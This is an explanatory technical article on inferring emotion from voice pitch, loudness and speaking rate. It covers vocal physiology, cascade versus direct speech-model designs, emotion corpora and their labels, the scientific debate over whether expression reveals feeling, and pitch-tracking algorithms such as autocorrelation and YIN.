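# Inferring a speaker's emotional state from pitch, loudness and speaking rate in voice-based AI systems

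## How emotion reaches the voice and how a machine reads it

Speech emotion recognition (SER) automatically estimates emotion from recorded speech. It relies mainly on prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, and on voice quality, which is how breathy, creaky or strained the voice sounds. Companies build it into voice assistants, call-centre software and game chat moderation, usually so that a program can respond differently to annoyed and contented speakers.

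Researchers describe an emotion either by name, such as anger or sadness, or by its place on two scales. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to frantic, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Rage and elation are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Manner of speaking is how someone talks, apart from emotion, such as whispering, shouting, hesitating, questioning, being sarcastic or reading aloud. A parent may whisper because the baby is asleep, without feeling any particular emotion. In practice the two categories overlap. Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, an undated page from a company that sells voice analysis, lists "excited" as both an emotion and a speaking style, and puts hesitation under a separate heading, vocal qualities.

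### What arousal does to the voice

*Voice Stress Analysis* (Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues, 2018) divides voice production into breathing, phonation and resonance. Air from the lungs builds up pressure beneath the vocal folds, two small bands of muscle and tissue that close across the airway in the larynx, until it forces them apart. A puff of air escapes, the folds snap together and the pressure builds again. The rate of this cycle, in hertz, is the fundamental frequency, or f0, which listeners hear as pitch. In sustained vowels it averages 235 Hz in women and 134 Hz in men, according to *Validation and enhancement of a vocal fold medial surface 3D reconstruction approach*. On their own the puffs make only a buzz. The vocal tract, made up of the throat, mouth and nose, strengthens some frequencies in the buzz and weakens others. Speakers produce different vowels by moving the tongue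 and lips, which shifts the strengthened bands, called formants.

Loudness depends mainly on the air pressure below the vocal folds. *Mapping vocal health risk for active vocal users across European urban soundscapes* cites measurements by Sundberg and colleagues in which doubling this pressure added about 10 decibels in professional male singers. Pitch depends on the cricothyroid, a muscle that stretches the folds so that they vibrate faster, and also on pressure. *Respiratory kinematics and the regulation of subglottic pressure for phonation* notes that more pressure raises f0 directly. People therefore tend to rise in pitch when they speak louder, so a system should not count the two changes as separate evidence.

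A speaker's usual pitch depends mostly on anatomy. Titze, Riede and Mau (2016), in *Predicting Achievable Fundamental Frequency Ranges in Vocalization Across Species*, attribute average f0 mainly to the length of the vocal folds, and the range around that average largely to the muscles that stretch them. Emotion shifts a speaker's pitch within that range.

Emotion reaches the voice through the nerves and the breath. The vagus nerve, which helps regulate the heart, also sends branches to the larynx, one of which controls the cricothyroid muscle. Tension in the laryngeal muscles stiffens the vocal folds and raises f0. An aroused speaker may also build up more pressure below the larynx. *Emotional and Interactional Prosody across Animal Communication Systems* gives this as one route by which emotion could alter both the strength and the frequency of the voice. Timing changes because speech and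 breathing use the same air supply. Phonation needs a flow of roughly 0.15 to 0.5 litres a second, so someone who needs more air than that has to restrain their breathing to talk clearly. Van Puyvelde and colleagues list badly placed breathing pauses among the effects of physical exertion, and faster articulation among the effects of emergencies. Voice quality changes with the way the folds open and close, which can make a voice breathy or pressed. The effects on the vocal tract are less consistent. Stress shifts the formants of some vowels but not others, and the direction varies.

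High arousal should therefore make a voice higher, louder and faster, and on the whole it does. *Good vibrations*, a 2020 review of how voices express positive emotions, found higher pitch and loudness in joy and amusement than in pleasure and contentment. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* reports that fear and anger generally change these measurements in the same direction as joy, and that arousal has been the easiest thing to detect from the sound of a voice. No similarly simple mechanism links valence to the voice.

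The size of the effect in ordinary stressed people remains unsettled. In *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker*, de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies that recorded people before and after a stressor, such as a mock interview, an oral exam or a shift in intensive care. On average, f0 rose by 0.55 standard deviations. But the results showed signs of publication bias, and when the reviewers corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished, the estimate fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

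The rise in pitch was 0.79 in spontaneous speech and only 0.14 in reading aloud. But seven of the eight groups who spoke freely consisted entirely of women, and groups that mixed men and women also showed a rise of just 0.14, so the gap is not clear evidence against testing a system on read sentences. The rise in mixed groups may be small partly because a standardised difference divides the change by the spread of the group, and in a mixed group the spread of pitch is already wide before any stress begins.

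Besides emotion, the voice is affected by exercise, alcohol, lack of sleep and thin air. *Mapping the Neurophysiological Link Between Voice and Autonomic Function* describes a small laboratory study in which mental arithmetic produced the largest joint rise in heart rate and f0 of all the tasks, though a person doing arithmetic need not be upset. People also change their voices on purpose, as when a receptionist sounds cheerful at the end of a long day. Psychologists call the bodily influences "push" effects and the social ones "pull" effects, and a microphone picks up both combined. Van Puyvelde and colleagues doubt that researchers will find a universal voice measure of stress, and suggest treating the differences between individuals as information in their own right.

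### One sentence, from microphone to reply

Suppose an assistant has offered to book a car service for this afternoon, and its owner answers, "Fine, do it tomorrow."

The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second. Software finds where the speech starts and stops and extracts that stretch. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* illustrates a live session in which the system measures each utterance when it ends. The program may then compute a few quantities, such as f0 (a later section explains how), loudness and syllables per second. Or it may pass the sound to a speech encoder, a neural network that has been trained on large amounts of speech and turns audio into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other models can process.

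Suppose the six syllables took 1.1 seconds, or about five and a half a second, and f0 averaged 190 Hz. These figures mean little on their own. A pitch of 190 Hz is between the male and female averages. It is more useful to compare the figures with the speaker baseline, which is the owner's usual pitch, loudness and rate. If the owner normally talks at 170 Hz and four syllables a second, the sentence was higher and faster than usual, which points to some arousal. The same recording would suggest tiredness or boredom if the owner normally talks at 210 Hz and six syllables a second. A system with no baseline has to compare the owner with the average of the people in its training data.

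A trained model next maps the measurements or vectors to an estimate, such as slightly raised arousal, slightly negative valence and annoyance of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented, but the format is common.) Hume AI's developer documentation suggests converting the scores into text and giving them to an ordinary language model, which in this case would receive the owner's words with a note that the speaker sounded mildly annoyed. The assistant might then confirm the change in four words and leave its questions about times, garages and a courtesy car until morning, instead of asking them right away. If the estimate is wrong and the owner is contented, a short confirmation does almost no harm. Saying "You seem upset" to someone who only has a cold does more, so the choice of reply matters as much as the quality of the estimate.

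### Transcribing first, or taking the audio directly

Many voice systems never estimate emotion from the voice because they start by transcribing the speech. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text and a language model answers the text, which engineers call a cascade. The later steps receive only the owner's four words and a comma, which are the same whether the owner was cheerful, resigned or furious.

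Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the loss a definition. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y whatever the system has to work out. The "acoustic surplus" is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the day on which the owner wants the car serviced, the surplus is about zero, since the transcript contains the answer. If Y is whether the owner is annoyed, the surplus may be most of what there is to know.

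The alternative is a speech language model, a language model extended to take audio as input and answer in text or speech. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model (the decoder) generates the answer. Because the speech is not first reduced to a written transcript, tone can in principle influence the reply.

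A voice model may encode a speaker's tone but fail to use it when answering. Koduru and colleagues took recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispered, and traced the style through four models. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's vectors identified the style 82 to 85% of the time for speakers who were not in its training data, against 14% by chance. When the researchers asked the three models that can answer questions to describe the tone in their own words, the answers were right only 20 to 54% of the time. For the sentence "Go to hell!" one model, Chroma-4B, answered "angry" in all seven styles, including the whispered and laughing versions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the classifier had labelled examples and chose from seven fixed options, while the models answered freely and the researchers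 sorted their answers into categories afterwards. Still, Chroma-4B was relying on the words when it labelled the laughing version angry.

The best of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech, but 30% of sad speech and under 4% of confused speech. It did well on styles that are physically extreme. Qwen2-Audio, which has a nearly identical encoder, recognised about 1% of whispers. Koduru and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Qwen2-Audio was trained to produce only text, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which encourages a model to retain information about how speech sounds. This seems plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways, including the projector.

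Billa ran the more practical comparison, testing cascades and direct models on the same recordings. On emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, a cascade working from the transcript alone got 52% right. Three direct models with openly available weights got between 30 and 44%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the cascade. Scriptwriters put much of the feeling into the lines, which helps explain why the transcript was enough to do so well. On sarcasm, Gemini beat the cascade by 68% to 60%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers can train models specifically to use tone. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that its model averaged 83% on questions about 11 kinds of information beyond the words, though the model's developers devised the 550-clip test themselves. Buyers cannot assume that a product uses tone because it is described as one that "takes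 audio directly". The quickest check is to play it the same sentence in several tones of voice and see whether its response changes.

Some systems combine the two designs. The assistant in the car-service example used a transcript for the words and a separate model for the tone. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta patent that takes a similar approach, with a device that transcribes what a person says and also analyses tone, pace, pauses and breathing.

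### History and present uses

Acousticians measured emotional speech long before computers could respond to it. For *Acoustical Manifestations of Emotional Speech* (1970), Williams, Stevens and Hecker recorded method actors reading a scenario written for the study. They reported that machines could extract some signs of emotion automatically, but that others appeared only as patterns a person could see in a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time. Rosalind Picard named the wider field "affective computing" in a 1995 paper and a 1997 book. By the 2000s there were many emotion recognisers, but they were hard to compare because each group used its own recordings and test methods. The Interspeech 2009 Emotion Challenge gave all participants the same task, using recordings of children talking to Sony's robot dog Aibo, with fixed portions for training and testing. Pretrained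 speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 (2020) later replaced hand-picked measurements for much of this work, and a single speech language model can now answer questions about emotion along with many others.

Commercial use has spread from games into telephone calls. Modulate, a Boston company, has helped moderate voice chat in *Call of Duty* since 2023. Dina (2026) reports in *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* that the company now also sells voice analysis for fraud detection, customer service and checking whether other companies' AI voice agents behave as intended. Its system combines more than 100 small audio models. Modulate says that, in its own comparison, the system was twice as accurate as general-purpose language models. Medical researchers have used the same kinds of vocal measurement to classify depression, bipolar disorder and Parkinson's disease.

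Hume AI's Audio Decisions API currently uses the direct design. An API lets one company's program send requests to another's, and Hume AI advertises this one as "One model, any question, straight from audio". A developer could presumably send in the owner's four words as sound and ask whether the speaker seems annoyed, without a transcript. The similarly named product in OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) uses text, images and structured data to choose from a limited set of answers. It connects to GPT-Live, OpenAI's real-time voice model, but tone would have to reach the decision step as a written description or a score. To support its approach, Hume AI cites research in which listeners in the United States and India distinguished at least 12 shared emotional meanings in prosody when the words were held constant. That research measured what listeners perceived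 in a voice, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

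## Choosing what to infer and where the labels come from

An emotion-recognition system can be designed to infer what the speaker feels, what the speaker expresses or what listeners perceive. Suppose the car owner in the earlier example feels worried about the cost of the service, expresses calm by keeping an even tone out of politeness, and sounds tired to a friend in the next room. A program trained on the friend's judgements would output "tired", which would be correct when measured against those judgements.

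The psychologist Klaus Scherer adapted Brunswik's lens model, an older account of perception, to describe how a speaker's feeling reaches a listener. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) summarises the process in three steps. The speaker encodes an inner state in cues such as pitch, the cues travel to the listener, and the listener decodes them by guessing the speaker's state. Speakers can hide what they feel, a poor phone line can damage the cues, and listeners can guess wrong.

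Which of these targets a model learns depends on its labels, the answers attached to the recordings it trains on. Researchers usually get labels by telling an actor which emotion to perform and recording the instruction, or by playing clips to listeners and asking what they hear. Few ask the speakers how they felt. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own arousal and valence. (A later section covers labels that users report themselves.)

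### How far apart feeling, expression and perception are

The emotion a speaker is asked to perform often differs from the one a listener hears, even when the speaker is trying to be clear. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) examines an Italian corpus called Emozionalmente, in which 431 speakers performed seven emotions on request and five listeners judged each of the 6,902 clips. Individual listeners named the requested emotion 66% of the time. The most popular answer among the five matched it for 79% of clips, because pooling votes cancels some individual errors. Reports of "human accuracy" for this task should therefore specify whether they mean one listener or a panel. Panels matched the request for 92% of neutral clips but only 67% of fearful ones.

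The gap between what speakers feel and what observers perceive can be much wider. MuSE, one of the two datasets with self-ratings, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own arousal and valence after each monologue, and observers rated twelve-second segments. El-Tawil and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. The comparison is slightly unfair because the ratings cover different lengths of speech, but averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue did not improve agreement on arousal.

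Models inherit this problem. El-Tawil and colleagues trained an audio-only model on listeners' ratings of podcasts and tested it on MuSE. Its arousal estimates scored 0.48 against the observers' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. The second score is awkward because arousal is what other people hear most clearly in a voice.

In the other dataset, IEMOCAP, self-ratings and observers' ratings agreed much better, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But its speakers were actors who rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging as observers. In MuSE, predictions of felt valence also improved, to 0.8, for monologues on matters of great personal importance to the speaker. But the best model there was a language model that used the transcript, and the same model had classified which monologues were important, so the result provides little evidence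 about inferring valence from the voice.

### Categories, scales and distributions

Categories are a fixed list and suit products that must choose between a few actions, like passing an angry caller to a supervisor. Most corpora use four to nine, though *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) uses 40. *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) notes that raters disagree when there are too many categories, and that the labels describe the speech poorly when there are too few.

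The usual lists of emotion categories come from theories of emotion and may not fit a product. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) reports that when raters could not find a suitable word and typed their own, they most often wrote "confused", "excited" or "concerned". A voice assistant probably has more use for detecting confusion than disgust. It makes sense to list the replies the product can give and then choose the categories that would affect which one it gives.

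Categories also hide intensity, so cold, quiet anger and shouting get the same label. Scales avoid this. Raters commonly score arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7, and the corpus stores the average. Dominance is how weak or strong the speaker seems, and it helps separate fear from anger, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Scales suit a system that follows a caller through a conversation or compares an utterance with a speaker baseline, because they capture small changes. However, scores such as arousal 5.1 and valence 2.8 don't determine whether an assistant should apologise or reassure.

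Some disagreement over categories seems to come from how people use the words. Busso and Narayanan had six IEMOCAP actors label their own improvised scenes. Adding any actor's labels to the ordinary raters' lowered overall agreement, and the actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the raters. When everyone used scales, the actors agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The actors apparently needed a more extreme state than the raters did before calling it "angry" or "happy".

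A distribution, or soft label, gives the share of annotators who chose each category. It suits a system that should be cautious when people would disagree about the emotion. Builders can combine the formats. MSP-Podcast includes categories, scales and every individual vote. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with both categorical and scale tasks.

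### Five annotators and one sentence

Suppose five annotators listen to the owner say "Fine, do it tomorrow" and give these invented answers.

| Annotator | Emotion | Arousal (1–7) | Valence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | annoyed | 5 | 3 |
| B | annoyed | 5 | 2 |
| C | annoyed | 4 | 3 |
| D | neutral | 4 | 4 |
| E | sad | 2 | 3 |

The majority label is "annoyed". It is simple to train on, but it discards what D and E heard, so the clip looks the same as one that all five found annoyed. The majority also depends on a single vote. If C had chosen neutral, the vote would have been 2–2–1, and the researchers would have had to drop the clip or break the tie. Giordano and colleagues break ties by taking whichever emotion comes first in the software's list. Averaging the arousal ratings hides the disagreement too. The average is 4.0, exactly the middle of the scale, although two annotators heard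 a fairly lively voice and one heard a subdued one.

The soft label is 0.6 annoyed, 0.2 neutral and 0.2 sad. It changes what a model learns, because training usually minimises a penalty called cross-entropy:

−Σ p(c) ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the label's share for emotion c and q(c) is the model's probability for it. Suppose one model assigns 0.98 to annoyed and 0.01 to each of the two alternatives, while a second assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the majority label, where p is 1 for annoyed and 0 for the rest, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.51, so training favours the first model, which is overconfident. With the soft label, they are 1.85 and 0.95, so training favours the second, which reproduces the split.

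The soft label also loses information. It does not show whether E hears sadness in everybody, or whether A thought the owner was partly annoyed and partly tired. Five votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all listeners would call the sentence annoyed, about a third of five-person panels would still give "annoyed" two votes or fewer. Neither label is direct evidence of how the owner felt.

Giordano and colleagues trained models on the Italian clips using either soft labels or single labels. Both kinds of model picked the panel's most popular emotion about equally often, with an unweighted average recall (the share of each emotion recognised correctly, averaged over emotions) of 74% for soft labels and 73% for single labels. The models trained on soft labels gave probabilities much closer to the panel's actual votes. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two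 distributions, was 0.51, compared with 1.22 for single labels. Soft labels may not be worth the trouble for a product that uses only the top answer, but they matter if the product uses the probabilities, for instance to decide when to do nothing.

Speech language models normally answer in words, but they can also supply a probability distribution over emotions. *Token-Level Logits Matter* (Halim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities a model uses to choose its words captured ambiguous emotions even when its written answers were unreliable.

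### Five widely used corpora

| Corpus | Speakers | Speech | Source of the label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB | 10 actors | Ten fixed German sentences | Instruction, checked by 20 listeners | 817 clips, 281 long withheld |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors | Two fixed English sentences | Instruction | 1,440 spoken clips |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | English plays and improvisation | Three raters watching video | 10,039 turns |
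| FAU-AIBO | 51 children | German speech to a robot dog | Five expert raters | 18,216 chunks |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,641 identified speakers | English podcasts | At least five raters | 267,905 turns |

Berlin researchers recorded EmoDB in 1998 to study how emotion changes pronunciation, not to train machines. Ten actors imagined suitable situations and spoke everyday sentences in an echo-free room. Twenty students named the emotion in each clip, and the team distributed only the clips whose emotion at least 80% of them recognised. For two decades, the public version lacked about a third of the recordings, including almost half of the sad ones but very few of the angry ones. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025) released the rest in *EmoDB 2.0*. The students' individual votes no longer exist, so nobody can tell which emotions the dissenters heard.

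Burkhardt and colleagues then trained one model on the clear clips and another on all of them. On four speakers outside the training data, the second model had higher average recall, with 90% against 83% on all clips and 95% against 89% on the clear ones. The test was small, and some of the gain may have come from the second model's larger training set. The original filter also had some merit, because clips with less agreement sounded less natural to the students, and some of the missing recordings may have been poorly acted.

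*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes recordings of actors saying sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in eight emotional tones. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* reports 60 spoken clips per actor. Livingstone and Russo asked the actors to bring on each feeling before speaking, using whatever technique they had learned, which may have brought what they expressed closer to what they felt. They chose the 24 actors from 58 who auditioned, taking those whose emotions came across most accurately, intensely and genuinely, so they would probably not have chosen a user with a flat or guarded voice.

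The IEMOCAP actors worked in pairs, performing plays and improvising scenes such as a passenger complaining about lost baggage. Raters watched the videos in order before choosing labels, so a model given only the audio has to reproduce judgements based partly on faces and earlier conversation. Even with the video and context, the raters' votes produced a single most popular label for only 75% of turns. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports that exactly two of the three raters agreed on 51% of turns, so all three agreed on only about a quarter.

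FAU-AIBO, the corpus from the 2009 challenge, contains recordings of children talking to a robot dog controlled by a hidden operator. Nobody told the children what to feel. According to *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025), raters labelled every word with one of 11 states, and researchers later grouped the words into chunks and merged the states into two or five classes. The five-class version includes "emphatic" and "motherese" (the way adults talk to babies), which are styles of speaking more than emotions. Researchers largely abandoned the corpus in the late 2010s, and many moved to smaller, less realistic sets of acted speech.

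MSP-Podcast is the largest of the five and the closest to ordinary adult conversation. Its makers cut podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and used existing emotion models to find turns likely to be emotional, since most talk is neutral. They first hired raters online, but in 2021 they noticed signs of bots, including whole batches labelled "happy", and switched to students. Each student received a weekly report ranking their agreement with the others, and those below a threshold had to practise on clips where they had differed from their colleagues. This weeds out careless work, but it may also teach students to match their colleagues' ratings, so ordinary listeners would probably disagree more than the students did. Even so, in 48,180 turns, or 18%, no single emotion got the most votes.

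Researchers often leave out disputed clips. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) drops MSP-Podcast clips labelled "other" or "mixed", and the baseline models in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) were trained only on clips above an agreement threshold. Dropping "other" and "mixed" clips would remove about 19% of turns from the final release of MSP-Podcast. Everyday speech is probably more ambiguous than the training data suggests. One MSP-Podcast test set consists of turns chosen without an emotion model, and *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) finds widely scattered votes for 34% of the clips in that set, against 20% in the training set. An assistant has to respond to ambiguous speech too, so a builder should at least keep disputed clips in the test data and report the results by level of agreement.

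Acted speech has a different weakness. Busso and colleagues warn that actors reading set sentences often exaggerate, so a model trained on them may miss milder emotion. Burkhardt and colleagues argue in its favour that people also express emotion deliberately, as a signal, and that clear recordings make it easier to compare models. Both points seem right, so acted corpora are useful for checking that a program works at all but are a poor basis for claims about customers on the telephone.

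### Whether expression reveals feeling

Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists argue that outward expression does not reliably show what a person feels, even when the labels are good. Much of the evidence concerns faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had facial movements that were even moderately consistent and specific, and viewers judged the emotions differently when they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence among people in northern Tanzania that emotion perception is universal, and attributes the ability to read emotion in faces to cultural learning.

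The same argument applies to voices. To indicate an emotion, a cue has to appear when the emotion is present and be rare when it is absent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one caller in ten is annoyed, and that 60% of annoyed callers and 20% of other callers raise their voices. In 1,000 calls, 60 annoyed people and 180 others will raise their voices, so if a system treats a raised voice as annoyance, three in four of the callers it labels annoyed will not be. A large experiment would still easily detect that annoyed callers raise their voices more often.

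Scherer replies that broad emotion words are the wrong level at which to look for consistency. In appraisal theory, people evaluate events as they unfold, for example as new, pleasant or in the way of a goal, and these evaluations, called appraisals, produce particular parts of an expression. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) extend the theory to observers in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, proposing that observers infer the appraisals first and then the emotion. Two angry people may sound different because they have appraised their situations differently. The theory is consistent with the variation that Barrett's side reports, but a voice system based on it would need appraisal labels, which none of the five corpora has.

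Alan Cowen, who founded Hume AI, argues that researchers have used too few categories. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) summarises the view of Cowen and Dacher Keltner that emotional experience is a continuous space with many dimensions, which a forced choice of label cannot capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* studied 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that 12 dimensions of facial expression distinguished the emotional experiences people reported. This is direct evidence about what people feel, but again it comes from faces. The prosody research that Hume AI cites covers only what listeners hear in voices, so Barrett could accept it.

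The two sides are partly answering different questions. Expressions can differ between emotions on average across thousands of people and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. A product has to work for one person at a time, and for arousal in spontaneous speech the MuSE result supports Barrett's view. MuSE is one dataset, but a company that wants to claim its system detects feelings should have to produce better evidence than this.

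### Wording the output

The system's output should state the judgement that its training labels record. Training on listeners' votes can support "sounds angry to most listeners", while training on RAVDESS can support only "resembles actors who were asked to sound angry". "The user is angry" is a claim about what the speaker feels, and would need to be tested against speakers' own reports.

A system should use the label "sounds angry to most listeners" only when the model predicts that more than half of listeners would agree, and someone has checked such predictions against real listeners. If the predicted share is lower, "sounds angry to some listeners" is accurate, but often the system should give no label. Who the listeners were also matters. Seventy-five students at one Texas university supplied about two thirds of the MSP-Podcast annotations, and people elsewhere may hear the same voice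 differently.

If the predicted split for the car owner's sentence is 0.6 annoyed, 0.2 neutral and 0.2 sad, the system could pass it to the language model as "sounds annoyed to most listeners, neutral or sad to others".

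## Measuring pitch, loudness and speaking rate

The recording of "Fine, do it tomorrow" contains 17,600 numbers, at 16,000 a second. To calculate a pitch of 190 Hz from these, software cuts the recording into short frames, finds how often the wave repeats in each one, and discards the frames in which the vocal folds were not vibrating. Several other measurements depend on this result, so an error in it can affect them too.

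### Finding the period

A frame must be long enough to hold a few cycles of the voice and short enough that the pitch barely changes within it. Praat, a free program that phoneticians use to analyse speech, sets the frame length from a pitch floor, the lowest pitch it can report. Praat's *Sound To Pitch* gives a standard floor of 75 Hz and a frame of three periods at that pitch, or 40 milliseconds. The frames overlap, so the program produces about 100 pitch values a second.

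The classic way to find the period is autocorrelation. The software shifts a copy of the wave by some number of samples, τ (the lag), multiplies it by the original and adds up the products:

r(τ) = Σ x(j) · x(j + τ)

Here x(j) is the jth number in the recording. The sum is large when peaks line up with peaks, which happens when the shift equals one period. If T is the period in seconds, then

f0 = 1 / T

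A wave that repeats every 8 milliseconds has an f0 of 1/0.008, or 125 Hz. Eight milliseconds is 128 samples, so r has a peak at a lag of 128. At 190 Hz the period is 84.2 samples, which falls between two whole lags, so the software fits a curve through the neighbouring values to locate the peak.

Some frames have no pitch because the vocal folds vibrate only during voiced sounds, such as vowels, "m" and "z", and not during "f", "s" or "t". Praat treats a frame as voiced if enough of its energy repeats from cycle to cycle and it is not much quieter than the rest of the recording. Mistakes in this decision leave gaps in the pitch track in the middle of vowels, or put pitch values in silence. Praat's *FAQ* lists five causes of gaps: pitch below the floor, pitch that moves too fast, irregular vibration, background noise, and a quiet passage in a recording that is loud elsewhere. Halving the voicing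 threshold can fill the gaps in a recording from a busy street, but in a recording from a quiet room it makes Praat mark unvoiced frames as voiced.

### Octave errors and better trackers

A wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10. Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* explains that background noise can make the 10-millisecond match look slightly better, so that a 200 Hz voice is measured as 100 Hz. Pitch can also be measured too high when a formant strengthens one of the voice's higher frequencies. For example, a 150 Hz voice with its first formant at 450 Hz may be measured as 450 Hz. Engineers loosely call both kinds of mistake octave errors, and these errors appear in the pitch track as sudden jumps by a factor of two or three. Real voices change pitch much more slowly. In the recordings used in *YIN, a fundamental frequency estimator for speech and music*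 (de Cheveigné and Kawahara, 2002), pitch seldom changed faster than an octave a second, or about a hundredth of an octave between one pitch value and the next.

Their method, YIN, replaces the products with squared differences:

d(τ) = Σ (x(j) − x(j + τ))²

Plain autocorrelation multiplies the wave by a shifted copy of itself and looks for the shift, or lag, that gives the largest total. This makes it sensitive to changes in volume. If the voice grows louder within a frame, the products at longer lags grow too, and the software returns a pitch that is too low. The YIN algorithm instead adds up the squared differences between the wave and its shifted copy. This sum, d, is zero when the two match exactly. On a small test set, the change cut gross errors (estimates more than 20% off) from 10% to 1.95%. YIN then divides each value of d by the average of the values at shorter lags, so that a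 very short lag isn't chosen merely because neighbouring samples are similar. That reduced errors to 1.69%. Next, it takes the first dip below a threshold of 0.1 instead of the deepest dip, since the true period is the shortest one that fits, and this reduced errors to 0.78%. Interpolating between samples and checking neighbouring moments for a better match reduced them to 0.5%.

In a fuller test on four databases, YIN made gross errors in 1.0% of cases and its best competitor in 3.1%. The reference pitch came from electrodes across the speaker's larynx. De Cheveigné and Kawahara left out creaky and other irregular voicing because it has no well-defined correct pitch. That is reasonable for testing algorithms, but people often creak in conversation, so a product will make more errors than the published rates suggest.

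Other trackers reduce octave errors in different ways. Since 2023, Praat's default method has filtered out high frequencies before the autocorrelation. According to Praat, this cut gross errors more than threefold on one database, though the method's voicing decisions may be less predictable. Praat's *pitch analysis by filtered autocorrelation* also describes a penalty for large pitch jumps between frames. *Harmonic Summation-Based Robust Pitch Estimation in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2025) combines evidence from several multiples of the period, then looks for a continuous path through the candidates.

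Neural pitch trackers learn from recordings with known pitch. CREPE, a well-known 2018 tracker, takes 1,024 samples of sound and gives a probability for each of 360 possible pitches. *SwiftF0* (Nieradzik, 2025) compared CREPE with older methods and a much smaller network. The percentages below are the share of voiced frames in which the estimate was within half a semitone of the true pitch, first in clean audio and then with household noise at a tenth of the signal's power.

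| Tracker | Method | Clean | Noisy | Time for 5 s of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praat | Autocorrelation | 89% | 84% | 7 ms |
| pYIN | Probabilistic version of YIN | 88% | 87% | 1,421 ms |
| CREPE | Large neural network | 71% | 72% | 5,508 ms |
| SwiftF0 | Small neural network | 90% | 90% | 133 ms |

The ranking may not hold for annoyed customers' speech, because Nieradzik developed SwiftF0 and the test material was synthetic Mandarin speech, synthesised music and singing. The running times are more informative than the ranking, and they show that CREPE took longer to analyse the audio on an ordinary desktop processor than the audio lasted.

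The percentages also exclude voicing decisions. In *Unsupervised Instantaneous Phase and Frequency Tracking by Inverse Voice Synthesis* (2026), pYIN was the most accurate tracker on voiced frames but the least accurate when unvoiced frames were included. Averaging pitch over a sentence requires both accurate pitch values and correct voicing decisions. Background voices can also cause errors because most trackers are designed for one speaker at a time, as *Robust Pitch Estimation and Tracking for Speakers Based on Subband Encoding* (2026) points out. If a television is on, the pitch track may switch between the user's voice and a newsreader's.

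### Semitones and the shape of the contour

Listeners hear pitch in ratios, so builders usually convert hertz to semitones:

s = 12 · log2(f / f_ref)

The reference f_ref can be any fixed frequency. Doubling a frequency always adds 12 semitones. A rise from 100 to 120 Hz and a rise from 200 to 240 Hz are both 3.2 semitones and sound equally large, but the second is twice as large in hertz.

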